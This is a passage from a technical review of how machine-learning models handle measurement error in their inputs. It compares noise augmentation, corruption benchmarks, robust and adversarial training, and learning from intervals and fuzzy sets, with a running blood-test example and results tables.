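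*Staying on the Manifold* (2025) also drops this term, but because the network fits every training outcome almost perfectly. Bishop's argument is more useful for measurement error, where patients with the same reading have different outcomes and a good model should not fit each one.

The approximation fails when the noise is large or the function has a sharp step. A step's slope is zero almost everywhere and infinite at one point, whereas training on noisy copies produces a gentle S-shaped curve.

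Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, describe training with noise as smoothing, which replaces the original curve with its average over nearby inputs. This description is accurate only where the inputs are spread evenly. Smoothing would leave a straight line unchanged, but in the running example the slope falls from 1.33 to 1.00 because readings near the average are more common than extreme ones.

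### Experiments with matching noise

In 1986, the computer scientist Ross Quinlan reported that decision trees, which classify a case through a sequence of questions about its attributes, can benefit from training data as noisy as the cases they will classify. He corrupted attributes by replacing their values at random with a set probability. At high noise levels, a correct tree did worse on noisy cases than an imperfect tree built from similarly noisy data. Cleaning the training data can therefore make a model less accurate if the same attributes will be noisy in use.

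In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test with neural networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They gave each pixel a probability p of being replaced by a random grey value, and varied p separately for training and test images. At every level of test noise, accuracy was highest when the training noise was close to that level rather than zero. For a fixed level of training noise, cleaner test images always gave higher accuracy, as in the linear case.

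When three quarters of the pixels in the training images were replaced, the networks still recognised 80% to 90% of clean digits. Tahmassebpur and colleagues show mathematically that when almost all pixels are random, very wide networks learn to compare a new image with the average image of each class and choose the closest match. This is an extreme form of flattening, because all finer distinctions are lost. In this regime, the ratio of signal to noise in the network's output is proportional to (1 − p)² times the number of training images, where 1 − p is the share of intact pixels. Halving that share therefore requires four times as many images to keep the ratio the same.

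Adding noise to a small share of the training images can be enough to make a classifier more robust to it. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and trained each network ten times. In one test they added salt-and-pepper noise, which turned 20% of the pixels black or white. A network trained on clean photographs classified only about 25% of the noisy ones correctly. When 10% to 20% of the training photographs were noisy, accuracy on noisy photographs rose to about 91%, while accuracy on clean ones fell only from about 92% to 91%. Training with strong blur or strong Gaussian (normally distributed) noise lowered accuracy on clean photographs more, especially when most of the training set was degraded.

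Applying the 10% rule to blood tests would be a mistake. A flexible network can learn different rules for noisy and clean photographs because black and white specks make the noise visible. Noise in a single blood value can't be seen this way, so the model has to use one compromise rule for noisy and exact values. If an analyst in the running example has exact training inputs and adds noise with a variance of 1 to a tenth of them, the slope is 2/1.1 = 1.82. When the model is then used on inputs with an error variance of 1, the mean squared error is 3.59, compared with 4.25 without augmentation and 2.25 with noise added to every record. The 10% rule therefore achieves only a third of the possible improvement.

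Results for sensor data are less impressive. In *Sensor-Specific Transformer (PatchTST) Ensembles with Test-Matched Augmentation*, Chandankar and Burchard (2025) identified exercises for a contest, using one-second recordings from movement sensors on people's wrists and ankles. The organisers had perturbed the test recordings with random jitter, changes of scale, small rotations and missing channels, and Chandankar and Burchard trained with the same four perturbations. Models trained on clean recordings scored 50.98 out of 100 on macro-F1, which weights all activities equally. Models trained on perturbed recordings scored 51.23, and an average of both scored 51.72.

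A gain of 0.25 on one test set could be chance, and it is small compared with the loss of almost 4 points that Chandankar and Burchard had seen when they tested a clean-trained model on perturbed recordings. Some of that loss must come from missing information, since no training can restore a missing channel. The perturbations in training may also have matched those in the test set imperfectly, because each training batch received only one of the four, while a test recording could contain several.

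### Corruption benchmarks and accuracy on clean inputs

Researchers commonly measure the robustness of image models with the common-corruptions benchmark, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019. It applies 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and snow, at five levels of severity. *ConwayNet* (2026) gives the formulas for the three kinds of noise, for pixel values x between 0 (black) and 1 (white):

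| Noise | Corrupted pixel | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | x + ε, with ε normally distributed | The same at every brightness |
| Shot | k/c, with k a random count that averages c·x | Variance x/c, so larger in bright areas |
| Impulse (salt-and-pepper) | 0 or 1 with probability c/2 each, otherwise x | Most pixels exact, the others lost |

The benchmark then clips pixel values to between 0 and 1. Even its Gaussian noise therefore isn't quite classical error, because a white pixel can become darker but not lighter.

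Accuracy on clean images is a poor predictor of accuracy on noisy ones. In *uTHCD-C* (2026), a benchmark of handwritten Tamil characters, three networks classified 97.7% to 97.8% of clean images correctly. With Gaussian noise, ConvNeXt's accuracy was still 97.8%, but EfficientNet's fell to 84.7% and RegNet's to 68.4%. The accuracy of a fourth network, MnasNet, fell to 0.7%. Training on clean images doesn't determine how a network responds to patterns that never occur in them, so networks that agree on clean images can have very different gradients in the directions of those patterns. Noise augmentation adds examples of such patterns to the training data.

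Adding too much noise to training images reduces accuracy on clean ones. In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) looked for a schedule that avoids this loss. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and added noise in one epoch after every five clean ones. In the noisy epochs, they also scaled each weight update to a chosen fraction of the size of recent clean updates. The table shows the results for Gaussian noise.

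| Size of noisy updates relative to clean ones | Error on clean images | Average error on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 25.7% | 52.6% |
| 0.4 | 24.9% | 47.5% |
| 1.0 | 25.6% | 45.1% |
| 2.0 | 26.9% | 43.5% |
| No scaling | 27.6% | 43.1% |

Weak noisy updates lower the error on both clean and corrupted images. Stronger updates reduce the error on corrupted images further but raise it on clean ones. The improvement on clean images can't come from matching the training noise to the test noise, because clean test images contain no added noise. The noise probably acts as a penalty against overfitting, like the penalty in ridge regression on small samples. When Wiemann and colleagues applied the same schedule to already trained networks on ImageNet, a much larger collection, the clean error fell by only 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points.

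### Noise of the wrong kind

Training on one kind of noise often gives little protection against another. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks to sort photographs into 16 categories. One network was trained on several kinds of distortion, including salt-and-pepper noise, but not on uniform noise, which shifts each pixel by a random amount between fixed limits. Another was trained on uniform noise but not salt-and-pepper noise. The two kinds look similar to the human eye, but accuracy on the kind left out was 11% to 14%, close to the 6% expected from guessing, whereas networks trained on that kind exceeded 70%.

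Recent results are mixed, but they suggest that training on one kind of corruption gives limited protection against others. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) reports limited transfer between corruptions, with Gaussian and impulse noise the most compatible pair. In *General Incomplete Multimodal Learning via Dynamic Quality Perception* (2026), three audio-video systems trained on partly masked inputs all lost accuracy under Gaussian noise. Wiemann and colleagues found some transfer. Training with Gaussian noise lowered the error on their benchmark's other corruptions, such as blur and snow, from 47.1% to 43.2%. A wider variety of training images seems to help more. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025), Siedel, Regmi and colleagues combined artificially generated images, changes of artistic style and other random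 transformations, and reached 93.5% accuracy on the corrupted version of CIFAR-10.

The shape of the noise doesn't matter for a linear model trained with squared error, because only the variance enters the penalty, but it can matter a great deal for a flexible model. Suppose again that the outcome is 1 for patients whose true marker level is above average and 0 for the rest. With normal error of variance 0.5, 72% of patients with a reading of 0.5 have the outcome. If instead 90% of readings are exact and the rest have normal error of variance 5, the overall error variance is still 0.5, but 98% of patients with a reading of 0.5 have the outcome. A model trained with normal noise of variance 0.5 would still predict 72%.

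Augmentation can be worse than doing nothing if the added errors are correlated differently from the real ones. Suppose the outcome depends on the difference between two independent markers, Y = 2(X₁ − X₂) + ε, with the same variances as before. In use, the analyser drifts, which adds the same error to both readings. The drift cancels in the difference, so a model trained on exact inputs still has a mean squared error of 0.25. An analyst who knows only that each reading has an error variance of 0.5 might add independent noise to both markers in training. The coefficients would then shrink from 2 and −2 to 1.33 and −1.33, and the mean squared error would rise to 1.14. The same assumption of independence produced the perturbed white-cell shares that no longer added up to 100% in the blood-test experiment.

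In images, neighbouring pixels often have similar errors. *Noisier2Inverse* (2025) trained networks to reconstruct X-ray scans from data with such correlated noise, then varied how far the correlation extended. In most cases the networks did best at the correlation they had been trained on. To get the correlation right, an analyst can use whole sets of differences between repeated readings instead of simulating noise from a formula. Half the product of the differences in two inputs, averaged over patients, estimates the covariance of their errors.

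### The cost of the copies

Making r copies multiplies the size of the training set by r, and each epoch takes about r times as long. Campagner and colleagues made 100 copies, which turned roughly 950 training patients into 95,000 records. The slowdown is greater for a support vector machine with a curved boundary. Its training time typically grows at least with the square of the number of records, so training on 100 copies can take 10,000 times as long. The copies don't slow down predictions from a trained neural network or linear model.

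Far fewer copies may be enough. In the running example with 100 patients and an added noise variance of 0.5, the ridge regression slope has a standard deviation of 0.085 across samples. Training on one noisy copy per patient raises this to 0.106, because the simulated errors add random variation to that of the sample. With ten copies it is 0.087, so more copies would reduce it only slightly.

Drawing fresh noise in every epoch avoids storing the perturbed copies and most of the extra computing. In Chandankar and Burchard's study, it added less than 7% to the time the network needed to compute a prediction. Wiemann and colleagues kept the number of epochs the same, and their training time did not change. But Reed and colleagues warn that a network needs many more presentations of the data to average over the noise, so the same number of epochs may be too few when the noise is strong.

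Finding the right noise level by trial and error takes more computation than tuning a penalty. *Stabilizing Machine Learning Prediction of Dynamics* (2022) uses networks in which only the last, linear layer is trained. In these networks, trying a new noise level requires recomputing all the inputs to that layer, while trying a new penalty only requires rescaling an existing matrix. For a linear model, there is no reason to make copies, because ridge regression with a separate penalty for each input gives the exact answer at once.

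A hundred copies of one patient's record also contain no more information about outcomes than the original. Software that treats them as a hundred patients will report margins of error about ten times too small. In cross-validation, all copies of a patient have to stay in the same fold. Otherwise the model is tested on patients it was trained on, and a flexible model can score well by memorising them.

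## Training against the worst error within a bound

Adding noise to the training data requires an estimate of how the errors are distributed. Sometimes an analyst knows only a limit, such as a manufacturer's promise that a sensor is never off by more than 2%. Robust optimisation needs only such a limit. It minimises the model's loss under the most damaging error that the limit allows. The resulting guarantee covers every error within the limit, but it makes the model conservative. In the running example, a model that ignores the error predicts better under ordinary random noise.

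### The min-max problem

Let W be the table of recorded inputs, with a row for each patient and a column for each input, and let Δ be a table of errors of the same size. The analyst first decides which error tables are possible. These form the uncertainty set. Robust least squares then chooses the coefficients b that solve

min over b of [ max over Δ of ‖Y − (W + Δ)b‖ ],

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, the square root of its summed squares. The inner maximum finds the worst error for given coefficients, and the outer minimum picks the coefficients whose worst case is least bad. *The Trimmed Lasso* (2017) contrasts this with total least squares, a "min-min" method that looks for the error that would make the data fit best. Total least squares steepens an attenuated slope, while robust least squares flattens it further.

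### A bound on each input gives the lasso

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, limit each input separately. The vector δⱼ holds the errors in input j for all patients, and its length may not exceed cⱼ. Because the length of a sum is never greater than the sum of the lengths,

‖Y − Wb − Σ bⱼδⱼ‖ ≤ ‖Y − Wb‖ + Σ cⱼ|bⱼ|.

Some error in the set reaches this limit. The residuals, Y − Wb, are the model's mistakes on the recorded data. If every error vector runs parallel to the residuals, with the sign that enlarges each mistake, the lengths simply add up. The worst-case loss is therefore exactly

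‖Y − Wb‖ + c₁|b₁| + c₂|b₂| + …

This is a form of the lasso. The usual lasso squares the first term, but the two versions have the same solutions once the analyst adjusts the strength of the penalty.

Suppose again that the error variance of the blood test may rise from 0.5 to 1. The extra error has a root mean square of √0.5, or 0.71. Xu and colleagues suggest setting the bound so that random errors exceed it only with a small, chosen probability. With normal errors and a probability of 5%, the bound on the root mean square is 0.79 for 100 patients and 0.72 for 10,000, so 0.71 is right for a very large sample. The table compares the resulting model with the naive one and with one trained on noisy copies.

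| Training | Slope | Error with the old blood test | Error with extra random noise | Error with the worst extra error of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.58 | 2.47 | 4.84 |
| Noisy copies | 1.00 | 1.75 | 2.25 | 4.12 |
| Robust least squares | 0.61 | 2.38 | 2.56 | 3.88 |

Robust least squares has the lowest mean squared error in the last column, as expected. The naive model's error in that column is higher than the 4.25 from predicting the average for everyone. But under random noise, robust least squares has the highest error. Its slope is what an analyst would get by adding noise with a variance of 1.80 to the training data, more than three times the actual increase.

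The bound limits the size of the error but not its direction. Let e be the root mean square of the residuals and r that of the errors. In a large sample, independent random errors are nearly at right angles to the residuals, so the mean squared error becomes e² + r²b². The worst error is parallel to the residuals and gives (e + r|b|)². It lowers the reading of every patient whose outcome is higher than predicted and raises the reading of every patient whose outcome is lower. An analyser that has no access to the outcome can't produce this extreme form of differential error.

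The same reasoning explains why the lasso sets coefficients to exactly zero. An error with a root mean square of 0.97 could erase the correlation between the blood test and the outcome, so if the analyst allows errors that large, the robust slope is 0. Random noise of that size would reduce the best slope only to 0.82.

Separate bounds let the analyst treat precise and imprecise inputs differently. In the earlier example with a second, exactly measured marker (correlation 0.5), the analyst can set c₂ to zero. The robust model's coefficients are then 0.32 and 0.84, compared with 0.86 and 0.57 for matching random noise. The robust model relies so heavily on the exact marker that its error under random noise is 2.47 instead of 1.96.

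### A bound on the whole table

An analyst may prefer to limit the total error in all inputs together. The worst error then spends most of this budget on the inputs with the largest coefficients. If the length of the whole error table (the square root of all its squared entries) is at most ℓ, the worst-case loss is

‖Y − Wb‖ + ℓ·√(b₁² + b₂² + …).

El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, interpret their solution as Tikhonov regularisation, the family that includes ridge regression. With the bound on the error, they can rigorously compute the strength of the penalty, which analysts otherwise find by trial and error. Averaging over random noise also leads to ridge regression, but with a penalty equal to the noise variance, which is smaller than the penalty here.

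The two bounds can be combined. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014) shows that the elastic net, a mixture of lasso and ridge regression, protects against both errors in single inputs and errors across the whole table. Other bounds allow large errors in only a few inputs at a time, which suits sensors that rarely fail together. These restrictions make the worst case less pessimistic, provided that the real errors obey them.

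### Adversarial training

Adversarial training limits the error in each record instead of each column. Researchers developed it to defend image classifiers against deliberate attacks, but the calculation is the same if the error comes from an instrument. For a linear model, the worst error for one patient moves the prediction away from that patient's outcome as far as the limit δ allows. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, write the resulting loss as the average over patients of

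(|Y − b·W| + δ‖b‖\*)².

Here ‖b‖\* is the sum of the absolute coefficients if each input can be off by up to δ, and the length of b if δ limits the length of the patient's error vector. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) shows that this problem can be equivalent to ridge regression or the lasso, and that it is convex, so a computer can find its exact solution.

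A limit on each record's error can be very pessimistic. In the running example, 95% of random errors with a variance of 0.5 are smaller than 1.39. If the analyst uses 1.39 as the limit, adversarial training gives a slope of 0, so the model doesn't use the blood test. Its mean squared error is 4.25, compared with 2.47 for the naive model.

Neural networks have no formula for the worst error, so the training program has to search for it:

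1. Start at or near the recorded input.
2. Calculate how the loss changes with each input value, and take a small step that increases the loss.
3. If the step leaves the permitted range, go back to the nearest permitted point.
4. Repeat several times, then train on the result with the original outcome.

This search, projected gradient descent, finds a bad error but not necessarily the worst one. Training with fewer search steps can fail almost completely. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) tested networks on the CIFAR-10 photographs. When the test used a search with many steps, a network trained with a single step classified 0.01% of images correctly, compared with 45.8% for a network trained with many steps.

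### A bound on how far the data can move

Distributionally robust training limits the distance between the recorded data and the data the model may meet in use. The usual measure is the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other by moving its points. In Stefansson and colleagues' version, only the inputs can move, not the outcomes. Each patient has an individual error limit, and only an average of these limits is fixed. The order of the distance, p, determines the type of average.

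At p = 2, the average is the root mean square, and the worst-case error falls mostly on patients whose predictions are already poor. With one input, this is the robust least squares in the table above. At p = ∞, every patient has the same limit, which is adversarial training. In the running example, a limit of 0.71 gives a slope of 0.61 at p = 2 and 0.71 at p = ∞. The slope is higher at p = ∞ because error can no longer shift from one patient to another.

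Stefansson and colleagues prove that, with more data, these methods' predictions for the training inputs approach those of the true coefficients, and that the analyst can choose δ without knowing the noise in the outcomes. Their proof lets δ shrink as the sample grows. That is appropriate if the training set is unrepresentative only by chance, but not if the inputs contain measurement error, such as a blood test's, that stays the same size as more patients are tested.

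Enlarging the bound to allow for measurement error can be overly conservative, because it admits distributions far from the true one. An analyst who knows the error's distribution can use it to exclude some of these. In *Is Noisy Data a Blessing in Disguise?*, Hsieh and Gan (2025) consider only distributions of true values that would resemble the recorded data after the known error is added. They prove that, under mild conditions such as errors that average zero, this approach is less conservative than treating the noisy data as clean. Their method is for decisions whose result depends on the true values, such as how to divide resources. A model that will receive only noisy readings has a different target, E[Y|W].

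### Random and worst-case error in many dimensions

The gap between random and worst-case error grows with the number of inputs. Take a linear score with d inputs, each with an independent random error of standard deviation σ. The score then moves by a typical amount of

σ‖b‖.

The error vector itself has a length of about σ√d. If an error of this length points in the direction of b, the score moves by

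σ√d·‖b‖,

which is √d times as far. For an image with 10,000 pixels, the worst error does 100 times as much damage as typical random noise of the same length. Random errors raise the score through some pixels and lower it through others, whereas in the worst case all the pixels push it the same way.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove that the factor of √d also holds when the boundaries between classes are curved, as long as the curvature is small. They also study errors that take the worst direction within a random subspace of m dimensions. To change a decision, such an error has to be √(d/m) times as long as the worst unrestricted error. With 10,000 inputs and m = 100, that is 10 times as long, compared with 100 times for random noise.

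This comparison assumes independent errors. If 10,000 readings share one calibration error and the model weights them equally, the error points exactly in the worst direction and moves the score 100 times as far as independent errors of the same size. This can happen without an attacker, so we can't conclude from the number of inputs alone that worst-case training is unnecessary.

### Why distance to the worst error can mislead

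Researchers often measure the robustness of a single prediction by the smallest change in the input that would alter the prediction. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, argue that this measure can rank predictions wrongly when the input errors arise by accident.

One reason is the shape of the boundary between classes. Suppose that two inputs have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. A patient at a distance of 1 from a straight boundary has a 16% chance of crossing it. If the patient is instead inside a right-angled corner of the boundary, at a distance of 1 from both edges, the chance is 29%, even though the shortest distance to the boundary is still 1.

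The other reason is that errors differ between inputs and between patients, which matters even for a straight boundary. If a patient is at a distance of 1 from the boundary, an error with a standard deviation of 2 in the direction of the boundary changes the prediction in 31% of cases, and one with a standard deviation of 0.5 changes it in 2%.

Scher and Trügler propose to estimate directly the probability that input errors change the predicted class. An expert describes the errors that are plausible for a given record, a computer draws many perturbed versions of it, and the model classifies each one. The prediction's robustness is the share of versions that keep the original class. The method works with any classifier because it needs only the classifier's outputs.

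They tested it on a neural network that predicts fog at Graz airport from ten weather variables. The weather data came with ten alternative estimates for every hour, which showed how uncertain each variable was and how the uncertainties were correlated. For many hours, the prediction was almost certain to stay the same, and a change was never more likely than not. The distance to the nearest input that would change the prediction could not have shown either fact. Ranking predictions by that distance also put some in a different order than ranking them by the probability of a change, both here and on two standard data sets about flowers and radar signals.

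The result depends on how the expert describes the errors. Centring them on the recorded value repeats the mistake in the blood-test experiment, because that value already contains an error. In the running example, the threshold for treatment is the average. For a patient whose reading is 0.5 above it, simulated errors around 0.5 would reverse the decision in 24% of cases, but a real second blood test would reverse it in 36%. The method accepts any distribution, so an analyst can avoid this mistake by choosing a different one.

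The precision of a share estimated by sampling depends on the number of draws, not on the number of inputs, and with 10,000 draws the standard error is at most half a percentage point. Scher and Trügler therefore seem too pessimistic when they say that their sampling works only with few inputs because nobody could explore a space of many dimensions thoroughly. The harder problems in many dimensions are describing the errors correctly and finding changes so rare that 10,000 draws would miss them.

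### The cost in accuracy

Most measurements of how much worst-case training reduces accuracy come from image classification. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones on undamaged images. The table covers the 90 models for which the accuracy of an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture was available.

| Images | Permitted change (pixel values from 0 to 1) | Models | Mean loss of accuracy, percentage points |
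|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 41 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Total length of 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per value | 10 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 30 | 8.5 |

These gaps don't perfectly isolate the effect of worst-case training, because the models also differ in other training details and some used additional data. Worst-case training also doesn't always lower accuracy on clean data. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) reports that worst-case fine-tuning of a network for accelerator data raised accuracy on clean recordings by 0.4%. Training data were scarce, so the perturbed examples probably reduced overfitting. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) found that adversarial fine-tuning had little effect on the clean accuracy of models for tabular data, but didn't always make them more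 robust.

For measurement error, accuracy under random noise matters more than accuracy under attack. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods and concluded that worst-case training generally protects best against random noise too. However, its noise scores count only images that the network classifies correctly without noise, so a network isn't penalized for getting clean images wrong. Multiplying each score by the clean accuracy gives the approximate share of all images that the network still classifies correctly with noise. The table shows this share for one network on CIFAR-10, trained for changes of up to about 0.03 per pixel value.

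| Training | No noise | Uniform noise up to 0.03 | Up to 0.08 | Up to 0.12 | Strong attack | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% | 0% | 3 |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 93.3% | 85.6% | 66.4% | 0% | 3 |
| Worst share of random errors | 89.9% | 88.7% | 78.9% | 61.4% | 0% | 61 |
| Hybrid | 86.4% | 86.1% | 84.7% | 82.4% | 44.0% | 160 |
| Worst case | 83.8% | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% | 46.3% | 30 |

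Training with random noise takes a tenth as long as worst-case training and gives accuracy 10 percentage points higher at the noise level used in training. Worst-case training is more accurate only when the noise is much stronger than expected, and even this advantage depends partly on the choice of training noise. A network trained with Gaussian noise classified 79.6% of images correctly under uniform noise of up to 0.12, the same as worst-case training. Under Gaussian noise at the same setting, its accuracy fell to 65.8%, compared with 76.7% for worst-case training.

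### Between the average and the worst case

Two rows of the table are compromises. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls worst-case training overly conservative and proposes letting the model fail on a small proportion of errors. One way is to draw many random errors for each record and train on the average loss of the worst few per cent. In the table, this reduces accuracy more than ordinary random noise does and gives less protection at every noise level.

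The hybrid method searches for harmful errors as adversarial training does, then trains on the error surrounded by the largest region of other harmful errors. Under random noise, it does better than pure worst-case training but takes five times as long. A simpler variant in the same benchmark changes only how the search measures harm. It reaches 87.6% without noise and 82.9% at the highest noise level, in 27 seconds per epoch.

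Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir also search for harmful errors but give the most extreme ones less weight in training. On the same kind of network, accuracy on clean images was 82.4%, close to the 82.0% of ordinary adversarial training. Under their strongest random noise, the share of all images classified correctly rose from about 63% to 66%, while accuracy under attack fell from 45.8% to 32.5%. They didn't include a network trained on random noise in their comparison, so their results don't show whether searching for harmful errors was worthwhile.

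A model that is better at recognising noisy images can be worse at resisting attacks. In an experiment in *DIGN* (2026), one way of training with noise improved recognition of noisy images (84.2% against 83.0%) but gave much lower accuracy under attack (46.0% against 70.0%).

### When a guarantee is worth the caution

Training against a worst-case bound is useful when errors are limited in size but don't behave like independent noise. Faulty sensors and drifting instruments are typical cases, especially if many inputs share the same fault. It also helps when a new instrument has a stated tolerance but no repeated readings, or when one large mistake does far more harm than many small ones. If repeated readings show ordinary random error and the aim is a low average loss, adding matching noise to the training inputs takes less computation and gives a more accurate model.

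The uncertainty set should contain the faults that can happen and as little else as possible. Suppose the analyst in the running example knows that the new analyser may shift all readings by the same unknown amount, at most 0.71 in either direction. A constant shift t adds b²t² to the mean squared error, just as random noise with a variance of t² would. The slope that minimises the error under the worst shift is therefore 1.00, which keeps the mean squared error to at most 2.25. Allowing every error with a root mean square of up to 0.71, including errors that depend on each patient's outcome, would reduce the slope to 0.61 and raise that maximum to 3.88.

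## Learning from intervals, fuzzy sets and distributions

In learning from imprecise data, a cell in the training table contains a description of what the true input could be, such as a range, instead of the usual single number, and the algorithm works with that description. Campagner and colleagues compared this approach with training on noisy copies in the blood-test experiment and found similar accuracy. This is unsurprising, because the approach is mostly equivalent to noise augmentation when the analyst already knows how the errors are distributed. It is more useful when the records differ, for instance because some contain exact values and others only ranges.

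### One blood count in three forms

Campagner and colleagues give the example of a patient with a white-cell count of 10.82 billion per litre, where the error has a standard deviation of 1.46. An analyst can represent this count in three ways.

An interval gives only limits, with no information about which values between them are more likely. With 1.96 standard deviations on each side, the record becomes "between 7.96 and 13.68".

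A probability distribution also describes how likely each value is. Here it is a normal distribution with a mean of 10.82 and a standard deviation of 1.46.

A fuzzy set gives each value a degree of membership between 0 and 1, which in this context means how plausible the value is. The Gaussian fuzzy set for this patient is

μ(x) = exp(−(x − 10.82)² / 1.46²).

(The paper's formula lacks the minus sign, without which implausible values would get the highest degrees.) Unlike probabilities, the degrees don't have to add up to 1. The α-cut of a fuzzy set contains every value with a degree of at least α, so a fuzzy set amounts to a series of nested intervals that widen as α falls. Destercke (2022), in *Uncertain data in learning*, uses the fuzzy set to represent all distributions that put a probability of at least 1 − α on each α-cut.

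| α | α-cut | Probability required | Probability under the normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.35 to 11.29 | 10% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 9.60 to 12.04 | 50% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 8.60 to 13.04 | 90% | 87% |

The normal distribution narrowly fails the last condition, so it and the fuzzy set imply slightly different things about the same patient, even though both use the number 1.46.

### The most and the least favourable value

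A model makes one prediction for each input value, so an interval leaves its loss undetermined. An analyst could train a model on every possible completion of the data and keep all the results. Hüllermeier (2013), in *Learning from Imprecise and Fuzzy Observations*, objects that this treats all completions as equally plausible. If we assume that the relationship is a straight line, completions that lie close to a line are more plausible than scattered ones. He therefore scores a model M by the most favourable value in each record's set S:

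optimistic loss = min over x in S of loss(Y, M(x)).

Minimising this loss selects a model and a likely true value for every record at the same time. For a fuzzy record, the loss is the average of the optimistic losses over all α-cuts. The pessimistic version replaces the minimum with a maximum, as in the min-max training of the previous section.

An example with seven patients shows the difference. The model classifies a patient as infected if their white-cell count is above a threshold.

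| Recorded interval | Infected patients | Uninfected patients |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 to 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 11 to 13 | 2 | 0 |

A threshold of 8 makes between zero and four errors, depending on the true values for the four patients in the middle row. A threshold of 10 makes one error, because it misses the infected patient in that row. Minimizing the optimistic loss gives a threshold of 8, while minimizing the pessimistic loss gives 10. *Imprecision in learning* (Destercke, 2016) gives a similar case, in which one model's total loss lies between 0 and 5 and the other's between 1 and 3.

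The optimistic version reaches zero errors only by placing the infected patient above 8 and the three uninfected ones below, although their records are identical. If infection begins at a count of 8, this placement is right and the threshold will work well on exact counts. But if the next patient is also recorded as "7 to 9", the threshold of 10 gives the best answer, "not infected", since that was true of three of the four patients with this record.

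### When each version misleads

For a linear model with slope b and the interval W ± d, both losses have simple formulas:

optimistic: (max(0, |Y − bW| − |b|d))²

pessimistic: (|Y − bW| + |b|d)²

The pessimistic formula is the loss from adversarial training. The optimistic one ignores mistakes of up to |b|d, so it ignores larger mistakes when the slope is steeper. In the running example, the blood test's error has a standard deviation of 0.71. The table shows the results of training on a large dataset when the intervals extend one or 1.96 standard deviations on each side.

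| Loss | Half-width d | Slope | Mean squared error on new readings | Mean squared error on exact inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (naive model) | 0 | 1.33 | 1.58 | 0.69 |
| Optimistic | 0.71 | 1.68 | 1.76 | 0.36 |
| Optimistic | 1.39 | 1.85 | 1.98 | 0.27 |
| Pessimistic | 0.71 | 0.71 | 2.16 | 1.91 |
| Pessimistic | 1.39 | 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

The optimistic version partly undoes the attenuation. This helps an analyst who wants the true relationship or will have better measurements when the model is used, but it worsens predictions from ordinary readings. The correction is also unreliable because the slope depends on the chosen interval width. As the intervals widen, the slope approaches 2.125, which is steeper than the true slope of 2. Hüllermeier gives the formula for imprecise inputs, but his experiments removed or switched labels, and he presents them as an illustration, not a validation.

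The pessimistic version exaggerates the damage from random errors, so it further flattens a slope that those errors have already flattened. Guillaume and Dubois (2015), in *Robust parameter estimation of density functions under fuzzy interval observations*, deliberately accept a similar exaggeration. They fit distributions to interval data so that the standard deviation is large enough to cover the imprecision. In the running example, the true marker levels have a standard deviation of 1. With the narrower intervals, their method would estimate it at 1.84 and its optimistic counterpart at 0.74.

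Both versions also ignore how the intervals came about. Couso, Dubois and Hüllermeier (2017), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Coarse Data*, use a die to show why this is dangerous. Someone rolls it 1,000 times and reports "3 or less" 300 times and "3 or more" 700 times. A roll of 3 fits both reports, so the die that makes the true rolls most likely to fall inside the reported sets is one that always shows 3. The optimistic version gives the same answer. But suppose we know that the reporter tosses a coin to choose between the two reports whenever the die shows 3. A die that always showed 3 would then produce about 500 of each report, and the actual counts imply that the die shows 3 at most 60% of the time.

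According to Couso and colleagues, the reporting process usually doesn't matter if every value inside a reported set had the same chance of leading to that report. Rounding meets this condition, since all counts between 7.5 and 8.5 become 8. A clinic that records a range only when a result looks alarming probably violates it.

### Nearest neighbours with error variances

Campagner and colleagues used three algorithms for imprecise data. The simplest is a version of nearest neighbours, which classifies a new patient by the diagnoses of the most similar training patients (here five). Each record is a normal distribution with a centre W and a covariance matrix Σ, and the squared distance between patients p and q is

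(W_p − W_q)ᵀ · ½(Σ_p⁻¹ + Σ_q⁻¹) · (W_p − W_q).

When the errors are independent, the distance divides each squared difference by the input's error variance, so a difference in a precisely measured blood value counts for more. But a blood value unrelated to the disease can dominate the distance if the laboratory measures it very precisely.

Averaging the inverse variances also exaggerates the distance when one record is much more precise than the other. Take two readings that are 2 apart, with error variances of 0.01 and 4. The squared distance is 2² × (100 + 0.25)/2, or about 200, which makes the patients look very different. But a gap of 2 is ordinary, because the difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of about 2. Dividing the squared gap by the sum of the variances instead gives a squared distance of about 1.

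### The support measure machine

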